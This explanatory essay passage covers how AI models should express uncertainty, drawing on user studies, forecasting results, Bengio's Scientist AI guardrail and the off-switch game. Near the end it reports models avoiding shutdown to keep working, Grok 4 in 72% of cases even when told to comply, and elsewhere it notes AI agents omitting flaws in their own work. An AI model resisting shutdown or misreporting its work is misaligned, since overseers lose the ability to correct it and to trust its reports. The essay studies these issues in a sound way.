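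People don't always prefer confident advice, either. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants liked the "Oracle" style of advice no better than more contemplative styles, and the most popular style offered an alternative framing. Every style made people more confident, including those that did not make them more accurate. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a reply helped them.

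Overconfidence can also damage trust later. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. But a confident error can reduce users' trust only if they discover it, and many errors go unnoticed.

### A percentage on every sentence

Readers may tire of percentages if every sentence has one, and miss the one that matters. Villavicencio and colleagues tested how much detail about uncertainty to show, although they did not measure fatigue. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words that was darker where uncertainty was higher.

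None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made people search the web less and open fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of checking. The single score had neither effect but made people less confident in their own answers.

The scores came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately did not select them for quality. The experiment therefore shows the effect of displaying typical scores, and calibrated scores might do better. It is still evidence against the assumption that more detail makes readers more careful.

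Nobody in these experiments used a system for weeks, so the evidence on fatigue is indirect. One warning sign is that explanations for refusals stopped helping when refusals became frequent. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* gives another reason to hedge sparingly, since a hedge on a correct answer may lead someone to reject it.

### Which formats to use

No experiment described here compared calibrated percentages, hedges, abstentions and plain answers on decisions with real stakes, so the choice of format has to rest on separate findings. Together, they support a slightly fuller version of the reply suggested earlier for the dishwasher owner: "Probably not. There is about a 30% chance that the pump fits, and the parts diagram would settle it." The number makes "probably not" precise, and the wording specifies what the 30% refers to. The reply is also short, so its length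 doesn't make the reader more confident than the evidence justifies.

The pointer to the parts diagram matters because people are more inclined to check evidence than to ask for a confidence rating. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users, looking up more information and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common ways to verify an answer, while asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. The source still has to support the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they offer weak support, but cautions that such effects come from controlled studies, while real conversations mix many signals.

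An AI model should give a number for its uncertainty about a claim when that number could change what the reader does. In a biography, it might give one for a date that someone plans to engrave on a plaque, but it needn't for the subject's favourite composer. People in the survey drew a similar distinction when asked when it was important to know that a chatbot wasn't confident, with 79% choosing health advice and 42% choosing role-playing and entertainment.

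Similarly, if even the lowest plausible chance that the £10 pump fits would justify buying it, the dishwasher owner doesn't need a number. It is enough to tell them the pump is "worth trying at that price".

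## Why does humility matter for questions about safety?

The dishwasher owner risks £10 on a second-hand pump, but a mistake on a safety question may injure people, and there may be few earlier cases to learn from.

Epistemic humility means having no more confidence in a claim than the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 5% risk of an accident, a model that writes "This is safe" is overconfident, and one that writes "I don't know" is reticent, because it withholds its estimate. Raising the figure to 20% to be careful isn't humble either, because the evidence doesn't support that much confidence in an accident. Caution should instead affect the level of risk at which the reader takes precautions, which can be very low when an accident would be severe.

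Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model how likely a software update is to disable the patient alarms. Postponing the update costs £20,000, and a failure would do £1 million of harm. At a risk of 1%, the expected harm is £10,000, so the hospital should install the update, but at 5% it is £50,000, so the hospital should postpone. The break-even risk is 2%, and if the model answers "I don't know", the engineer can't tell whether the risk is above or below that.

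It takes many updates to settle such questions by experience. If the engineer considers 1% and 5% equally plausible, her overall estimate is 3%. Twenty similar updates without a failure would lower it only to 2.2%, still above the break-even point, because there is a 36% chance of seeing no failures in twenty updates even if the risk is 5%.

The Brier score penalizes errors in small probabilities only lightly. Stating 1% for an event with a 5% chance adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty, the same as stating 54% for an event with a 50% chance. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about 13 times as heavily as the second, so it is better suited to testing estimates of rare, severe outcomes.

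### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Policymakers want to know whether AI models help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models.

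The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

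Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect is positive. An AI model could report the trial to a policymaker in three ways.

| What the model reports | What the policymaker may conclude |
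|---|---|
| "There was no significant difference." | AI doesn't help novices, so precautions can wait. |
| "I don't know whether AI helps." | The trial was uninformative, and AI might multiply success tenfold. |
| "About 1.4 times per task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62." | AI probably helped a little. It may have doubled success, but a much larger effect is unlikely. |

"No significant difference" is accurate but easy to misread as "no difference". Hong and colleagues planned their trial for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success, since it had only about a 36% chance of detecting one.

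Answering "I don't know" leaves out the upper end of the range, which is probably the most useful number for policy. A rough calculation from the published range gives about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success on a typical task. That is reason to act for a policymaker who would pay for precautions against a 10% chance of doubling. Policymakers who feared a tenfold increase from these models have reason to worry less.

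The 1.4 estimate applies to single tasks. Cubing it to cover three tasks would give a misleading 2.7, since the estimated effect on completing all three central tasks, from the same statistical model, is only 1.32. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the figure doesn't measure whether a novice could set up a project alone. It also describes models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case for frontier models, and an answer that quotes it today should include the caveat that newer systems may help more.

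Experts would have benefited from humility too. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The ratio they expected, 2.25, was within the trial's range, but both percentages were far too high.

### Checking a probability for a single event

As with the second-hand pumps, a forecaster's record on many different one-off events can show whether events it gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. This answers one objection to giving odds on safety questions, which is that nobody can check a probability for something that happens once.

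Researchers now have forecasting records for AI. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in its training text. AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that in 2025, frontier models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly did worse than the base rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence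 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity, though it has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the age of the human forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

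Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. On prediction-market questions, the older GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. A copied price is still a good probability to use. But few safety questions have a market, so a system that depends on prices may do much worse on them.

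The record also covers mostly short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have resolved so far, mainly those with the shortest horizons. Safety questions are often conditional, such as how likely an accident is if a company removes a safeguard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

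Probabilities of very rare events are even harder to check. If a model states a risk of 0.1% a thousand times and is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. A model can partly avoid this problem by splitting the event into more common failures. Suppose a gas leak becomes dangerous only if an alarm and a valve both fail, and that the alarm fails in 5% of tests and the valve in 2%. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%, and testers can check the 5% and the 2% with several hundred trials each. But if one power cut can disable both devices, the chance could be as high as 2%. The model should therefore say that its 0.1% estimate assumes the failures are independent.

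### When experts disagree by decades

According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

Some experts see no special problem in the missed forecasts, since events with a 5% chance do happen. AI capabilities also tend to advance together, so several years of misses may amount to one large mistake. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates and adjusting them slightly works badly for AI. They suspect that it works better to reason from broad trends such as scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data.

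These differences help explain why expert groups disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most intellectual work. The answer "Experts disagree" is too reticent when a model could also describe how much they disagree and assess their arguments. Giving a single date without mentioning the disagreement would be overconfident.

Suppose one group puts the chance of such AI by 2035 at 60% and another puts it at 10%. A model that finds both views equally credible should estimate 35%. It can also work out what would change its mind. Imagine that the first group gives an 80% chance that AI agents will complete month-long projects unaided by the end of 2028, and the second group gives 20%. If the agents succeed, the first view becomes four times as credible as the second and the estimate rises to 50%. If they fail, it drops to 20%. (This keeps each group's forecast for 2035 fixed, although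 both would probably revise it.)

A useful reply would then be: "About 35% by 2035. Forecasts range from 10% to 60%, mainly because people disagree about whether recent progress will continue. I would raise this to about 50% if AI agents can complete month-long projects by the end of 2028, and lower it to about 20% if they can't." A reader who rejects the equal weighting can still use the rest of the reply.

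The model also has to state which event it is forecasting, because some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. One group may be forecasting AI that can do most office work, while another also requires robots that can do manual work.

A model should take each group's estimate from what the group has published rather than try to imitate its reasoning. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to adopt the view of people who expect rapid progress doesn't work, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the view implies.

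### Reports on the model's own work

People who supervise AI agents increasingly rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did. If an agent writes that a safety check passed when it is only fairly sure, the supervisor may skip an inspection that would have caught a fault.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it said the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to fail to mention flaws in code it had written. Early testers also reported that it flagged doubts about its work more often and made fewer unsupported claims, according to The Indian Express. These are the developer's own claims, and the newspaper notes that outside testing might give more objective results.

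"Four times less likely" is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The share of flaws the model fails to mention could have fallen from 40% to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. The figure also doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a supervisor has time to inspect 10 of 100 changes, and 10 of the 100 contain flaws. Inspecting 10 at random finds one flaw on average. If the model's stated confidence is good enough that six of its 10 least certain changes contain flaws, inspecting those 10 finds six.

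A good report separates what the model did from what it believes. The model should check the log to see whether it ran the tests, instead of saying it is 90% sure. A probability is useful when the model has to make a judgment, such as whether untested code works: "I changed four files and ran the tests for three, which passed. The fourth has no tests, and I think there is about a 70% chance that it works." Models tend to trust their own answers too much, so a separate request that presents the code as someone else's may give a better estimate.

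### Scientist AI: estimating the chance of harm

Some researchers want to make a system's safety depend on its estimates of uncertainty. One proposal, Scientist AI, comes from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version in which Scientist AI estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if that probability crosses a threshold.

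*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the part that makes the estimates, called the Predictor, to state the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the available evidence. The training data separates claims from facts so that the Predictor doesn't simply repeat what people write. A forum post about the dishwasher would enter the data as "a user wrote that the pump fits", and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the pump fits.

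The Predictor's training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the Predictor would have no incentive to lower an estimate of harm to get someone to go ahead with an action. A chatbot, by contrast, may learn to please people because their approval shapes its training. Ordinary code that people can inspect would then release or withhold each of the Predictor's predictions.

In this version, the code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. With a factor of 2, it would block an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 3%. It would also block one that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million, although the added risk is 10,000 times smaller. Such a guardrail could easily abstain too often when the initial risk is tiny.

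*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and Cohen, 2024) considers what to do when several theories fit the evidence. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being true and puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, another has an 8% chance and puts it at 2%, and a third has a 2% chance and puts it at 60%. The weighted average risk is about 1.5%, which a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow. A more cautious guardrail could use the highest figure, 60%, and block the action. The true risk can't be above that figure if one of the theories is right. But an action is nearly always dangerous under some far-fetched theory, so somebody has to decide which theories are too unlikely to count.

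Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, they group possible Predictors by fit to the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because causing a serious disaster would take many consistent underestimates of harm, and a randomly chosen Predictor would almost never make them. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards those underestimates.

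Both expectations could be wrong. The theorem assumes a limit on C, and the case for a small R depends on how neural networks behave in practice, which only experiments can settle. The group also hasn't built the whole system. The 2026 paper specifies what converting text into claims and facts has to achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

Another objection is that an honest Predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove safety relative to what the evidence supports, and they accept that the evidence may not reveal every danger. This limitation is serious where there are few precedents, because the Predictor may give a new kind of accident a low probability for lack of data. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

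A Predictor might also hold beliefs that it doesn't express. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor would have to state the intermediate claims behind a slow, reasoned estimate, and that training would penalize claims whose probabilities don't fit together. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since some internal beliefs might not be expressible in words.

### The off-switch game: doubt about what people want

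Scientist AI uses uncertainty about harm, while *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a machine's uncertainty about what a person wants. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and give a human the chance to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the human would value the action.

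In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise, she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob should ask.

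Rob gains less by asking when it is more confident. With a range of −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than acting at once, as long as the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones. If Rob has any doubt about whether the action is good, asking is strictly better.

However, people make mistakes, and Neth points out that Rob might also mishear Alice. Suppose Rob is as likely to mistake a yes for a no as a no for a yes, whatever the hotel is worth to her. With the range of −40 to 60, asking is better unless Rob mishears more than about 31% of the time. With −10 to 90, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. A confident machine may therefore ignore people even when their instructions are nearly always right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds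 that if the human's reasoning is imperfect, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Sometimes a machine should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also shouldn't make a machine as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An overconfident robot was hard to correct, while an underconfident one was ineffective because it couldn't tell which actions to propose.

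Neth mainly objects that the proof assumes an agent that always values information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because new evidence can mislead. An agent that uses sets of probabilities instead of single ones may also prefer not to learn. Even an ordinary agent may have reason to avoid information if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and perfect updating takes more computation than any realistic machine can manage.

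Rob may also stop deferring to Alice once it has studied her choices enough to be sure what she wants, because it then gains nothing by asking. This is harmless if Rob is right, but if its designers gave it mistaken assumptions about how her choices relate to her wishes, it could become certain of the wrong thing and stop deferring just when she needs to correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors in the machine's model of what people value remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot can learn about the human in other ways, it may disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

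In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much such designs are needed. He argues that existing arguments don't show that machines would resist shutdown when their actions threaten a catastrophe, and that technical solutions to the problem make models perform worse. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked on math problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept working 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the avoidance rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test by a DeepMind team, three models always complied once the instructions explained how to shut down.

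Thorstad takes this to mean that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. That explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring. In the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure whether its user wants it to finish the task or shut down has a reason to let the user decide. These models usually kept working despite that uncertainty.
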